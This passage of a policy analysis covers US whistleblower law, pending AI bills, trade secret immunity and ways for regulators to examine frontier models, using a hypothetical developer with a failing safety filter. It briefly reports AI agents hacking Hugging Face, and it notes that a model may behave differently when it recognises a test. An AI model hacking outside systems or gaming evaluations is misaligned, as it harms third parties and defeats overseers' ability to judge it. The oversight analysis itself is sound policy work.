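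Without clear permission, the tester would take less legal risk by bringing the memo to a lawyer, and then to the Attorney General if she suspects a violation or meets section 1107.1's test for danger. The drawback is that METR's researchers may be better able than the Attorney General's staff to judge whether the filter fails.

### The evaluator's own position

An evaluator may also find something a regulator should know. Gitau and colleagues list examples: a developer reports only favourable results, designs a test that predictably understates a model's abilities, misrepresents results to regulators, or releases a model despite serious warnings.

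Suppose an employee of METR finds that Fernhill has told the public its filter works when the memo shows that it fails. She sends the memo in confidence to California's Attorney General, although the access agreement forbids it. Fernhill and METR could each act against her, and Fernhill could also act against METR:

| Possible response | Her or METR's legal position |
|---|---|
| Fernhill sues her over a trade secret | The 2016 immunity covers any individual, so it protects her |
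| Fernhill sues METR over a trade secret | The immunity does not cover organisations |
| Fernhill sues for breach of the access agreement | The immunity may not apply, and the defence would have to rely mainly on public policy |
| Fernhill ends METR's access | No American whistleblower law clearly prevents this |
| METR dismisses her | Section 1102.5 probably protects her if she works in California |

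Section 1102.5 helps her because its wording does not require that her own employer committed the violation. But it limits only what METR can do to her, since Fernhill does not employ her. New York's section 740 would help her less because it protects reports about the employer's own activities. Section 1107.1 does not cover her because it protects employees of frontier developers, and METR is not one.

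Losing access may be the most serious threat to an outside evaluator. Fernhill cannot cut the funding of an evaluator that takes no payment from it, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But METR cannot study Fernhill's internal records without Fernhill's cooperation, and other developers might refuse to host an evaluator that had reported one of them. An evaluator's managers may therefore discourage a report even if they sympathise with it.

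AIWI wants Congress to extend a pending whistleblower bill to people in this position, but contracts could solve part of the problem sooner. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly and have clear ways to escalate a concern. If the access agreement listed reporting to a regulator as one of those ways, Fernhill would have consented in advance, which would protect METR as an organisation as well as its staff. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such assessments may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in the developer's decisions. A route to a regulator would give the findings more weight, though it might also make developers less willing to grant deep access.

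Without such a clause, an evaluator is safer answering a legal demand than volunteering information. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified by invitation at a U.S. Senate hearing on AI agent incidents in September 2026 (Painter, 2026). An invitation does not release a witness from a confidentiality agreement, but a valid subpoena generally overrides one, and many agreements expressly permit disclosures that the law compels. METR has published a table of the evidence it could not discuss, and an authority with power to investigate Anthropic could use that table to draft its demand.

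## Bills before Congress, 2025 to 2026

American regulators usually learn what employees and evaluators know only if a developer consents or an insider takes a legal risk. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by September. A few of these bills would change how regulators get this information. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect insiders who report. The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act would require developers and independent auditors to send information to the government.

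### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Charles Grassley introduced the bill, S. 1792, in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced a companion bill in the House. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would forbid employers to dismiss, demote, threaten, blacklist, harass or otherwise punish a person for reporting either of the following:

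- an "AI security vulnerability", which is a lapse in security that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology
- an "AI violation", which is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security

The rule on security would help an engineer who found that anyone in Fernhill's building could copy the weights of its new model. She would not need to show that Fernhill had broken a law or that a theft would be catastrophic.

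The bill covers far more people than California's SB 53. It sets no threshold of computing power or revenue, and it includes current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their jobs. Both the contractor who attacked Fernhill's safeguards and a sales engineer who found the memo in a shared folder would qualify.

A person could report to "the appropriate regulatory official or the Attorney General", to any regulatory or law enforcement agency, to any member or committee of Congress, or to a supervisor or a colleague with authority to act. A report to the government's AI specialists at CAISI might not qualify, because CAISI is not a regulator. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR.

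A dismissed whistleblower would complain to the Department of Labor. If the department did not issue a final decision within 180 days, she could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. She would need to show only that her report contributed to the dismissal. If she won, she would get her job back, double back pay with interest, and her legal costs.

The bill allows an employee up to six years to sue, and sometimes longer if she discovers the relevant facts late. But she must first complain to the department, and those complaints follow the procedures of a law protecting aviation workers, which sets a 90-day deadline. An employee who relied on the six-year limit could therefore lose her claim after three months.

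### Dangerous but legal models

The bill's most important provision would protect reports of danger even when nobody has broken a law, but the bill contains no immunity from trade secret claims. Suppose Fernhill plans to release its model with the failing filter, has made no false statement about it and is violating no statute. If the salaried safety tester sends the memo in confidence to a federal regulator, the bill would prohibit Fernhill from dismissing her for it. Fernhill could still sue her for disclosing a trade secret, because the 2016 immunity applies only to reports of a suspected violation of law.

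The bill doesn't require any company to respond to a danger, so a court would probably find that Fernhill violated no law by failing to act. She could argue that the term "AI violation" makes Fernhill's inaction a violation, but the bill uses that term only to define which reports it protects.

Fernhill could also use its trade secret claim to attack her job protection. The bill protects only a "lawful act" of providing information. Fernhill could argue that if giving the memo to the regulator was misappropriation, it was not lawful, and the company was free to dismiss her for it.

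The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects only a "lawful act", but this limit causes less trouble there. Employees use the statute to report fraud and similar violations, so the 2016 trade secret immunity usually makes their confidential disclosures to officials lawful. The problem arises when Congress protects reports of dangers that are not illegal but does not extend the immunity to those reports.

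The tester would have a good answer, because findings about dangerous models are nearly always confidential and Fernhill's reading would leave the danger provision with little to protect. She could also rely on the common-law privilege to disclose secrets that concern public safety, and argue that the lawsuit is unlawful retaliation because the bill forbids harassment and covers how companies treat people after they leave. A court might accept all of these arguments, but she would have to risk a lawsuit to find out.

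Bullock and Arnold conclude that the bill's anti-waiver clause, which also bars agreements that would force her into arbitration first, "clearly resolves the NDA issue". That is largely right, because Fernhill could not use an NDA to justify dismissing her. But the clause does not block a trade secret claim, which rests on a statute, so Fernhill could bring one even if she had never signed anything.

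The bill has the opposite gap for breaches of state law, because its first kind of "AI violation" includes only breaches of federal law. If the tester reported that Fernhill had broken its published safety framework, in violation of SB 53, the 2016 immunity would cover her, but the new bill would not protect her job on that ground alone. She would have to show a danger as well, or rely on California's own protections.

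### "Failure to appropriately respond"

In July 2026 Gitau and colleagues published an analysis of the bill for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), a think tank. They support the bill but want Congress to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond". Federal employees have been protected for decades when they disclose a "substantial and specific danger", however anyone responded to it, so courts know how to apply that standard. It is unclear what an "appropriate" response is. Gitau and colleagues warn that a whistleblower would have to establish both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that a company could cite any cosmetic measure in its defence.

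The bill protects the engineer if she reports conduct that she "reasonably believes" is an AI violation, so she would not have to prove that Fernhill's response was inadequate. She would still need reasonable grounds for thinking it was inadequate, and she may not know what executives have decided to do about her finding.

The wording also makes early warnings riskier than late ones. On the day the bioweapons score arrives, Fernhill has had no time to respond, so it has not yet failed to respond. An engineer who alerts a regulator that afternoon might lack protection that a colleague could get by waiting a month. Internal reports have the same problem. The first warning to a manager gives Fernhill its chance to respond, so it may come too early to count as a report of a failure.

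The deletion would do companies little harm. A company that finds a dangerous capability, blocks access to the model and starts repairs is behaving as it should, so a law might reasonably keep some condition that discourages employees from sending its secrets elsewhere. But the "substantial and specific danger" standard already provides much of that protection, because a model that nobody can use is less likely to endanger anyone.

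Bullock and Arnold, researchers at LawAI, read the same provision more favourably. They treat the danger ground as the bill's most important feature and do not object to the wording about the company's response. They think the bill balances safety and secrecy sensibly because it protects reports to officials and managers but not to the media, and because fears of highly speculative harms would probably not qualify. They also emphasise that it would require little of companies, which would have to refrain from retaliation but would not have to do anything new. They wrote in mid-2025, before SB 53 became law.

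### Proposed amendments

Gitau and colleagues propose many other changes, but none would grant immunity from trade secret claims. The lack of that immunity may be the bill's most serious fault.

They would add an anti-impeding rule, modelled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17, to make it unlawful merely to keep a contract that employees could reasonably understand to forbid reports. Sayidali and colleagues also argue for such a rule, saying that the bill now helps only people who have already spoken. The proposed fines, up to $10,000 for an individual and 1 percent of worldwide annual revenue for an organisation, apply to violations of the bill's ban on retaliation. Congress would need to put the anti-impeding rule in the same subsection as that ban, or nobody could be fined for breaking it. For Fernhill, 1 percent would be more than $5 million, compared with the $10,000 that California's Labor Commissioner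 can impose.

Another amendment would protect anyone to whom a company has given access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement. This would cover METR's staff, whom Fernhill does not pay, and METR itself, because the amendment protects organisations as well as individuals. Fernhill could then face a claim if it cut off METR's access in response to a report. Sayidali and colleagues accept that breaking a company's terms of service can be a fair reason to remove a tester's access, but worry that a company could use those terms against a tester who finds something inconvenient.

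The amendments on pay and immigration address pressures that are especially strong at AI companies. Median pay for an Anthropic engineer is about $557,000 a year, according to self-reported figures, and roughly half of it is equity. If a court excluded equity from an engineer's back pay, doubling the award would do little more than replace what she had lost. Gitau and colleagues would therefore expressly include equity in back pay. They would also treat an employer's withdrawal of visa sponsorship as retaliation, and let an affected worker stay in the country and work for up to two years at a time while her case continued.

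Other proposals would:

- cover breaches of state AI laws, and reports to state regulators
- protect people who help a colleague make a report or refuse an unlawful order
- presume retaliation if a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report, as California law does
- let a court or agency act before the case ends
- make deliberate retaliation a crime

The criminal provision is unusually severe. Retaliation would normally carry up to one year in prison, but up to five years if the victim had disclosed a substantial and specific danger. Since the bill exists largely to protect such disclosures, the five-year maximum would apply to much of the retaliation it forbids. This provision could drive away some of the bill's Republican and industry supporters.

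Gitau and colleagues disagree most sharply with Bullock and Arnold about disclosures to the public. They would protect disclosures to the press or other researchers if official channels had failed, if the danger was imminent and serious, or if the employee reasonably believed that reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation. Employees might often believe the last of these, so the exception could become quite wide. It would be much better suited to a general warning that Fernhill's filter fails than to the exact sequence of questions in the memo.

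### The defense authorization amendment

The bill went to the Senate's health, education, labor and pensions committee on the day Grassley introduced it. The bill tracker wtfvote.us lists no later action on its page *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons tried a faster route by proposing nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defense authorization bill, which Congress passes every year.

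The Congressional Record (2026) lists their proposal as Senate amendment 6115, one of more than 200 amendments that senators submitted to the defense bill on 24 June. The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", which left it available for later debate and did not reject it. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, were still comparing the full House's bill with the Senate committee's version, which suggests that the full Senate had not yet passed its own. If so, the amendment still needed a vote, or agreement from the negotiators who write the final text.

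Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reported in October that a separate bill would direct the secretary of defense to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. Such reporting could alert the Pentagon to a failing safeguard without an insider's help. Whether the requirements covered developers with "other transaction" agreements would depend on how the bill defined a contractor.

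### The Great American AI Act

Bullock and Arnold expect whistleblowers to remain useful even if the government gains other ways to obtain information. The SEC already had extensive powers, yet by mid-2025 it had paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 informants. The Great American AI Act would combine whistleblowing with other ways for the government to obtain information. Obernolte, a Republican, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a discussion draft in June 2026.

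Section 113 of the draft Great American AI Act would forbid retaliation against whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Sayidali and colleagues find that it shares the main strengths of Grassley's bill, such as protecting reports inside and outside the company and keeping disputes out of forced arbitration. They say it also shares that bill's weaknesses, because it leaves out unpaid testers, does not expressly protect equity, and does nothing about restrictive NDAs until someone has spoken.

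The draft's reporting duties could matter more for Fernhill's memo, since SB 53 would not normally require the company to report such a failure. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) defines a "critical safety incident" to include "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" and sets no minimum amount of harm. Fernhill would have 15 days to report the failure in confidence to the director of CAISSI (then under its earlier name). The definition makes no exception for failures in tests, though the company might argue that such a failure is not an "incident".

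This duty would also help insiders. If Fernhill missed the deadline, it would have broken federal law, so an employee could report the failing filter as a suspected violation and claim the 2016 immunity. The draft would also let any member of the public, including contractors and outside testers, report an incident confidentially. However, the director would have to review developers' reports but not the public's.

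The draft's ban on false statements is narrower than SB 53's. It would prohibit knowingly inaccurate statements about catastrophic risk only in the report that a developer publishes with a new model. The ban would not apply if a Fernhill executive praised the filter in an interview.

### Audits and confidentiality

Large developers would also have to hire an independent auditor licensed by CAISSI. The auditor would examine them at least twice a year and could demand unredacted records, access to systems and interviews with staff. A developer could impose security and confidentiality rules if they were "narrowly tailored" to protect its secrets, and the auditor's report would have to describe any material limits on access. The developer could therefore require auditors to examine model weights on its own machines, but it probably could not refuse to show them the memo.

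Anthropic could redact METR's published report, but under the draft the director could obtain an auditor's unredacted report and supporting material on request. Both would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. An auditor that decided a developer's violation posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Attorney General within seven days, even if that put its access at risk.

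The draft gives auditors immunity from claims for losses from a catastrophe, but not from claims that they disclosed a secret. An auditor making a report the draft requires would rely on its duty to report, because a company could hardly sue it for obeying the statute. If the auditor volunteered the same evidence to another agency, it would have less protection.

The draft would let developers redact trade secrets from what they publish on terms similar to SB 53's, but it would also let the Secretary of Commerce set procedures for redactions and standards for justifying them. This partly addresses Hattingh's complaint that nobody checks trade secret claims.

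The trade association NetChoice objected that the audits and data sharing "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The objection has some force because the draft would give more people access to the same secrets. State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident and audit reports, and the federal Trade Secrets Act does not bind their staff. The draft leaves the security of those transfers to regulations. But it does not require anyone to send the government model weights, which would be the most damaging thing to leak.

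In exchange for these duties, the draft would limit state law. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes a three-year ban on state laws that regulate how companies develop models. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) presents the draft as raising the best state rules on transparency, audits and retaliation to national standards. The federal duties in section 111 would also expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. Developers would have a year to publish their first frameworks, so an insider might have only two years to report that her employer had broken one.

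### The FRONTIER Act and access before release

In July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill. Obernolte's office describes it as part of the same framework in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Like the draft, it would require large developers to adopt safety frameworks and submit to outside scrutiny. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation judged the bill better than the draft but still in need of major changes.

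The audits would be annual. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the "publication of the redacted audit report and its transmittal" to an under secretary, the Attorney General and any state attorneys general who have opted in. Read literally, those officials would receive the same redacted report as the public. That is much less than the draft offered, which gave CAISSI's director access to the full report and the evidence behind it. Developers could also redact their public reports on new models to protect trade secrets and "risk-prevention mechanisms". Fernhill could claim that its filter is a risk-prevention mechanism and redact the description of it, including the fact that it fails.

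LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill went to two House committees on 23 July. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, sought a September committee vote and new language on containing AI systems.

Senator Mark Warner has proposed an AI Safety Board that would have access to models 45 days before release. In that time, the board could repeat Fernhill's bioweapons test and perhaps discover the failing filter. But access to a model does not reveal what its developer already knows, so without the memo the board could spend weeks looking for a fault that two engineers had already documented.

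| Bill | Who is protected or must report | What may or must be disclosed | To whom | Effect on NDAs | Immunity | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, and the nearly identical Senate amendment 6115 | Current and former employees and contractors | Security lapses, federal violations and failures to respond to danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress and managers | Cannot waive the bill's rights | None in S. 1792 | S. 1792 sent to committee, May 2025; amendment submitted, June 2026 |
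| Great American AI Act | Whistleblowers protected; developers and auditors must report | Safety incidents, internal risks and audit findings | CAISSI's director and participating state attorneys general | Unenforceable against whistleblowers | For auditors, against claims over a catastrophe | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Large developers must report | Annual audit reports | Federal officials, participating state attorneys general and the public | No obstacle when the company itself submits | Not needed when the company itself submits | Sent to two House committees, July 2026 |

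The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any of these proposals that has not become law by then will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

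## How a statute could bring technical evidence to oversight bodies

As drafted, these bills would leave an engineer open to a trade secret suit if she reported a model that is dangerous but legal. Whoever reintroduces them in the next Congress can fix this. Existing laws on railways, toxic chemicals, defence suppliers and critical infrastructure deal with similar problems, and a legislature could adapt them to AI.

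### Danger as a ground for reporting

A statute that protects only insiders who suspect a violation of law gives courts a fairly firm test, but it may not cover Fernhill's memo if the company has promised nothing about its filter. In 2025, a draft report by a California working group on frontier AI seemed to suggest a compromise that would protect reports of danger only if the company had broken its own policies. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, advised against it because it would discourage companies from adopting strong policies. Fernhill, for example, could reduce its engineers' protection by deleting promises from its safety framework.

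Other laws protect reports of danger directly. A federal statute protects railway workers who report "a hazardous safety or security condition" in good faith. Illinois protects employees in every industry who report a "substantial and specific danger" to health or safety, nearly the same standard that covers federal employees. LawAI gives the example of a model that, with a little manipulation, provides extremely effective guidance on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. The Illinois standard would probably cover a report about that model, but California's danger rule probably would not, because conventional explosives are not among the weapons the California rule lists.

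A clause for AI could read:

> A person may report information to the Office if the person reasonably believes that it shows a violation of law, or shows that an AI model poses a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security.

A broader rule will bring in more weak reports. An engineer may misread a score, and hundreds of people may write in to say that AI in general frightens them. The word "specific" excludes such general fears from protection. To help its staff sort the remaining reports, the Office could ask each person to name the model, the test and the harm they expect, without requiring anyone to predict a number of deaths.

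### Immunity for the disclosure

The same test should decide whether the engineer keeps her job and whether Fernhill can sue her. Otherwise she could keep her job but lose her savings in a trade secret case. The immunity also needs to cover claims for breach of contract, conversion and unauthorised computer access, because companies have brought all of these claims against people who took documents to a lawyer or an agency. The EU's Whistleblower Directive already protects people from liability under trade secret law and NDAs.

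The American immunity of 2016 protects only individuals, so a testing organisation such as METR cannot claim it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers a precedent for protecting organisations, since it gives companies liability protection when they share data on cyber threats. That protection is temporary. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a stopgap measure keeps it in place until 11 December, and that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035. An AI immunity would be more useful if it were permanent, because engineers would not have to follow votes in Congress to know whether they can report.

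The most serious objection to a broad immunity is that rivals could use it to steal secrets by hiring each other's staff. Limiting the recipients removes most of that risk, because a competitor learns nothing from a confidential letter to an official. But an engineer could still copy the weights, claim that she meant to report something, and take them to her next job. The statute can exclude weights without much loss, since she can tell officials where the file is and they can examine it there:

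> No person is liable under any contract or any law on trade secrets, property or computer access for disclosing information in confidence to the Office or an attorney in order to make a report. The same protection covers copying records that the person had permission to open, if the copying was reasonably necessary for the report. It does not cover copying model weights.

The phrase "in order to make a report" replaces the word "solely" in the 2016 immunity, so an engineer would still qualify if she was also motivated by dislike of her manager. The parties could still dispute how many files were "reasonably necessary" for her report. A court could settle most cases early with the sworn statement Menell proposed.

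### Contracts and notice

An engineer who has never heard of the immunity will rely on the wording of her NDA. The anti-impeding rule that Gitau and colleagues propose would help her because it depends on how an employee would read the contract. Under that rule, Fernhill could not defend a frightening clause by saying that its lawyers never meant to enforce it.

The rule would make developers revise many old contracts, including those with suppliers and testers. A legislature could lower the cost, and give notice to everyone at the same time, by supplying the wording itself:

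> No developer may make, keep or enforce an agreement that a reasonable person could read as forbidding, delaying or penalising a report to the Office. Every confidentiality agreement must include this sentence: "You may give information in confidence to the Office at any time, and you do not have to tell us."

Leaving out the sentence would itself be a violation, unlike leaving out the notice under the 2016 law, and the Office could find the omission by reading the contract. The last words of the sentence would also rule out terms that require workers to tell the company when an agency contacts them, the kind of term for which the nuclear regulator cited Holtec.

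### Contractors and evaluators

Courts and agencies have read lists of protected people narrowly before. Gitau and colleagues cite two senators who said that the Department of Labor's narrow reading of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress took eight years to correct this.

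An AI statute should therefore name contractors, unpaid testers and evaluators' staff as protected from the start. It also has to say whom they can hold responsible for retaliation. A rule against retaliation by "employers" would do little for a METR researcher shut out by Fernhill, because Fernhill does not employ her. Gitau and colleagues would solve this by defining an employer to include any entity that can influence a protected person's work under a written contract, whether or not it pays that person.

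Developers might respond by inviting in fewer outsiders, since every evaluator would become a possible informant. This is a real drawback while deep access remains voluntary, but it would largely disappear if the law required large developers to admit independent auditors, as the Great American AI Act would.

### The office that receives the evidence

Most whistleblower laws let people report to a wide range of officials, few of whom could tell whether a test log proves that a filter fails. LawAI recommends a designated office or hotline, and notes that the federal laws protecting railway and trucking workers often direct an agency to set up a process for reporting hazards. It adds that companies would worry less about their secrets if that office or hotline were the only protected channel.

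Secrets are safer if the Office is the only channel, but its head might be close to the industry or under political pressure to ignore a report. A statute could limit the damage by treating descriptions of a flaw differently from instructions for exploiting it. The engineer could tell Congress, an inspector general or a state attorney general that the filter fails and how serious the failure is. She would send the exact questions that defeat it only to the Office, unless the Office had failed to act within a fixed time.

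The Office would need secure storage, an anonymous inbox that lets officials ask follow-up questions, and staff who can repeat a test. Bullock and Arnold warn that without such preparation there may be "no clear chain of command" for handling what insiders disclose, so officials could receive critical information and never use it. Deadlines would help here:

> The Office must acknowledge each report within seven days. Within 30 days it must test the claim, refer it to a body with power to act, or tell the person why it has done neither.

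When LawAI wrote its recommendations, it thought the unit belonged in the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which was then responsible for collecting reports from AI developers. CAISI, also part of that department, knows more about testing models. A unit separate from CAISI could borrow its scientists without depending, as CAISI does, on developers' consent. Hiring would be hard in either place, because companies pay engineers several times a federal salary.

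### The power to demand evidence

An insider may know that a damaging record exists without having a copy. The Office therefore needs power to demand it.

The broadest existing federal model is section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on mobilising industry for national defence. The U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* lets the president require reports, inspect a person's records, "premises or property", and take sworn testimony, as necessary or appropriate to administer the act. The president can also use this power to study whether American industry can support national defence. Anyone who willfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The section also contains limits that an AI law could copy. Before officials make a demand, a competent authority must define the demand's scope and purpose and make sure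 no other agency already has adequate data.

President Trump has said that this act and other national security laws already let the government rein in AI threats, but *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reports experts' warnings that nobody has tested such tools against frontier models. The act is also due to expire on 11 December 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the date from 30 September as part of a stopgap spending measure, which became law in September according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. A separate bill would extend the act by five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. Section 705 provides that its power continues for two years after the act ends, but the Code also lists the section among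 those that terminate, so Fernhill could contest a demand made in those two years.

A permanent power, tied to AI risk and not to the defence industry, could read:

> The Office may require a developer to produce records, answer questions under oath and allow tests of a model. The Office must first state in writing the risk it is examining and why the evidence is relevant.

Companies will object that compulsory access will make their staff stop writing things down, which is probably the strongest argument against it. If the state can obtain every memo, a cautious lawyer will tell engineers to discuss failing safeguards by telephone, and Fernhill's own managers will know less about their model. The legislature could respond by requiring large developers to record each safety test, its method, its result and the decision that followed, and to keep those records for five years, so that a missing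 record would itself be a violation.

A statute that required companies to keep records would preserve test logs, but not opinions that engineers never wrote down, such as that a filter's whole design is unworkable. If the statute also let officials question people under oath, they could learn some of what was never written down. It could also encourage candour by limiting how officials may use a finding that a company volunteers.

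### Limits on use

The federal programme for critical infrastructure information gives companies the strongest form of this assurance. It covers information about the security of systems such as power grids and water supplies, if the company submits it voluntarily and marks it with a statement that it expects protection. According to the U.S. Code (2024), such information is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act and state public records laws, and submitting it does not waive trade secret protection. If the company submitted it in good faith, no authority may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. Under the eCFR's *FOIA exemptions and restrictions on use of PCII*, agencies may not use it for other regulatory purposes unless both the company and the programme's manager agree.

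If AI law copied all of this, Fernhill could send the memo to the government, and a regulator could not then rely on that copy to order a repair. The programme's restriction does not cover information that an agency has used legal authority to compel, and an agency that obtains the same information independently may use it as other laws permit. But a company would still have an incentive to volunteer its worst findings early and argue later about which copy an official had relied on.

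A narrower promise would keep most of the benefit. The Office could give up the power to fine a company for a failure that the company reports promptly, and keep every power it needs to protect the public:

> If a developer reports a safeguard failure within seven days of discovering it, the Office may not fine the developer for that failure. The Office may still order testing, a repair or a delay in release, and may penalise false statements about the failure.

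Fernhill would then have a reason to send in the memo during its first week. After that, Fernhill would lose the protection, and an engineer who knew the discovery date could report the delay.

### Testing claims of secrecy

Two chemical safety laws distinguish between keeping trade secrets from the public and keeping them from the government, which companies often talk about as if they were the same. Under these laws, the company gives the agency the full information, and the only dispute is over what other people may see.

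Under section 14 of the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company that wants the EPA to keep information confidential must make that claim when it submits the information. It must state that it has protected the information and that no other federal law requires disclosure. It must also state that it has a reasonable basis to conclude that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm and that others could not readily discover the information by reverse engineering. A company official must certify that the statement is true, and for most kinds of information the company must also substantiate the claim.

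The EPA then has 90 days to decide. It must review almost every claim that hides a chemical's identity, and a representative sample of at least 25 percent of the others. Approved claims last ten years, and the company can renew them. Companies don't have to substantiate claims for some categories of information, such as manufacturing processes and sales data, and those claims have no fixed expiry.

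The act gives health and safety studies much less protection. Its confidentiality rule does not stop the EPA from releasing such a study if the chemical is on sale, or if the law requires testing or advance notice of it. The EPA must still withhold any parts that reveal how the company makes the chemical.

This scheme suits Fernhill's evidence, which divides in the same way as the pesticide data in *Monsanto*. The company would not have to justify keeping the weights from the public. The Office could publish the bioweapons score unless doing so would create a security risk. It could also publish the memo's conclusion without the exact questions. A ten-year claim is too long for AI, though, because a model may be obsolete in two years. A claim over a test result could instead expire when the company withdraws the model.

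Industry lawyers have long disliked the rule on safety studies. Bergeson, Roberts and Engler (2019) point out that the studies are expensive and argue that access should reflect the intellectual property in them. Their complaint is reasonable where a competitor can use a published study to support its own product. A rival couldn't use a score for Fernhill's model to show a regulator that its own model is safe. But Fernhill would have a good reason not to publish a new and efficient test method.

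The second law, the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, gives communities information about hazardous chemicals at nearby plants. Section 322 lets a company withhold only a chemical's specific identity from its reports. The company must name the chemical's general class instead and send the EPA an unredacted copy with its reasons for withholding the identity. State officials must still identify the chemical's harmful effects and tell anyone who asks. After an accidental release, the company cannot withhold the identity, since EPA (2022) guidance excludes release reports from trade secret claims.

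Anyone may petition the EPA to disclose a withheld chemical identity. The agency has 30 days to decide whether the company's reasons would be sufficient if true, and only then examines whether they are true. Both sides can go to court over the result. Hattingh found this kind of challenge missing from California's AI law. The initial paper review takes little work, which matters because rivals and campaigners might file petitions in bulk.

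An AI version could combine the two laws:

> A developer may not withhold information from the Office as a trade secret. To withhold it from the public, the developer must give the Office the full text and a reason for each redaction. The Office must rule within 90 days on any redaction of a test result or safeguard failure. Any person may petition for a ruling on other redactions.

The statute should say what happens if the Office misses its deadline. Under the chemicals law, a claim survives if the EPA fails to rule on it, so a backlog benefits the company. Under the opposite rule, the Office would end up publishing legitimate secrets whenever it was short of staff. A reasonable compromise would be to publish only a one-sentence description of the finding if the Office missed its deadline. The company would also need notice and a chance to sue before the Office published anything the company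 had claimed as a secret. The chemicals law generally gives companies 30 days' notice, but none when the EPA must act against imminent and substantial harm. Under *Monsanto*, a constitutional challenge would be harder if the legislature set these terms before developers submitted anything.

### Leaks and onward sharing

Somebody could steal or leak any copy of a secret that the government holds. The Toxic Substances Control Act covers more people than the general federal law against leaks, because it punishes anyone who obtained protected information under its confidentiality section and willfully discloses it to a person not entitled to it. The maximum sentence is a year in prison. An AI statute could use the same wording to cover the Office's contractors, visiting experts and state partners.

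The act also lets a state obtain confidential information to enforce a law, but only if the state has an agreement with the EPA and protects the information with procedures comparable to the EPA's. A similar rule for AI would let California's Attorney General see the memo once the state had a secure place to keep it. By contrast, the Defense Production Act lets the president lift confidentiality by deciding that secrecy is contrary to the interest of national defence, and it does not require officials to warn the company first.

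Congress's access is harder to restrict. Under both chemical laws, an authorised committee can get everything the EPA holds by asking in writing. A good reason to keep this rule for AI is that it would let legislators find out if the Office had ignored a warning. If the material includes instructions that could help someone build a weapon, the statute could direct the Office to show them to members in a secure room without providing copies.

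None of this stops a skilled hacker, so the Office should hold little that is worth stealing. It does not need to hold the weights. It can keep the score and the memo's conclusion on ordinary secure systems. It can store the questions that defeat the filter on machines with no internet connection, and delete the questions once Fernhill has made a repair and the Office has checked it.

### Examining weights without taking them

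Officials can learn most of what they need to know about a model while its weights stay with the developer. There are four ways to do this, and a legislature should know what officials can prove with each.

In on-site testing, officials visit Fernhill and use its machines to put their own questions to the model. They can also change the model's settings or switch off its safeguards to learn what a thief could do with the weights. The results hold only for the questions they ask, and the model may answer differently if it recognises a test. Officials who rely on Fernhill's staff to load the model also can't be sure that they are testing the right one.

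With controlled remote access, officials work from their own offices through a connection that prevents downloads. This is cheaper and lets them return whenever they have a new question. But Fernhill runs the system they connect to, so it could send their questions to a safer model. It could also study the questions, unless officials can have logging turned off, as the EU's rules allow.

Secure hardware could let officials run secret questions on the model without showing them to Fernhill, and without Fernhill exposing its weights. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that the machine's owner cannot read, then produce a signed record, called an attestation, of which software was loaded. A valid attestation is strong evidence that a particular program ran on a particular file, but it does not show that the test was a good one, and it is only as reliable as the chip.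 Security researchers have broken such chips when they had physical access to the machine, so the Office would want a say in where the machine is kept and who can open it.

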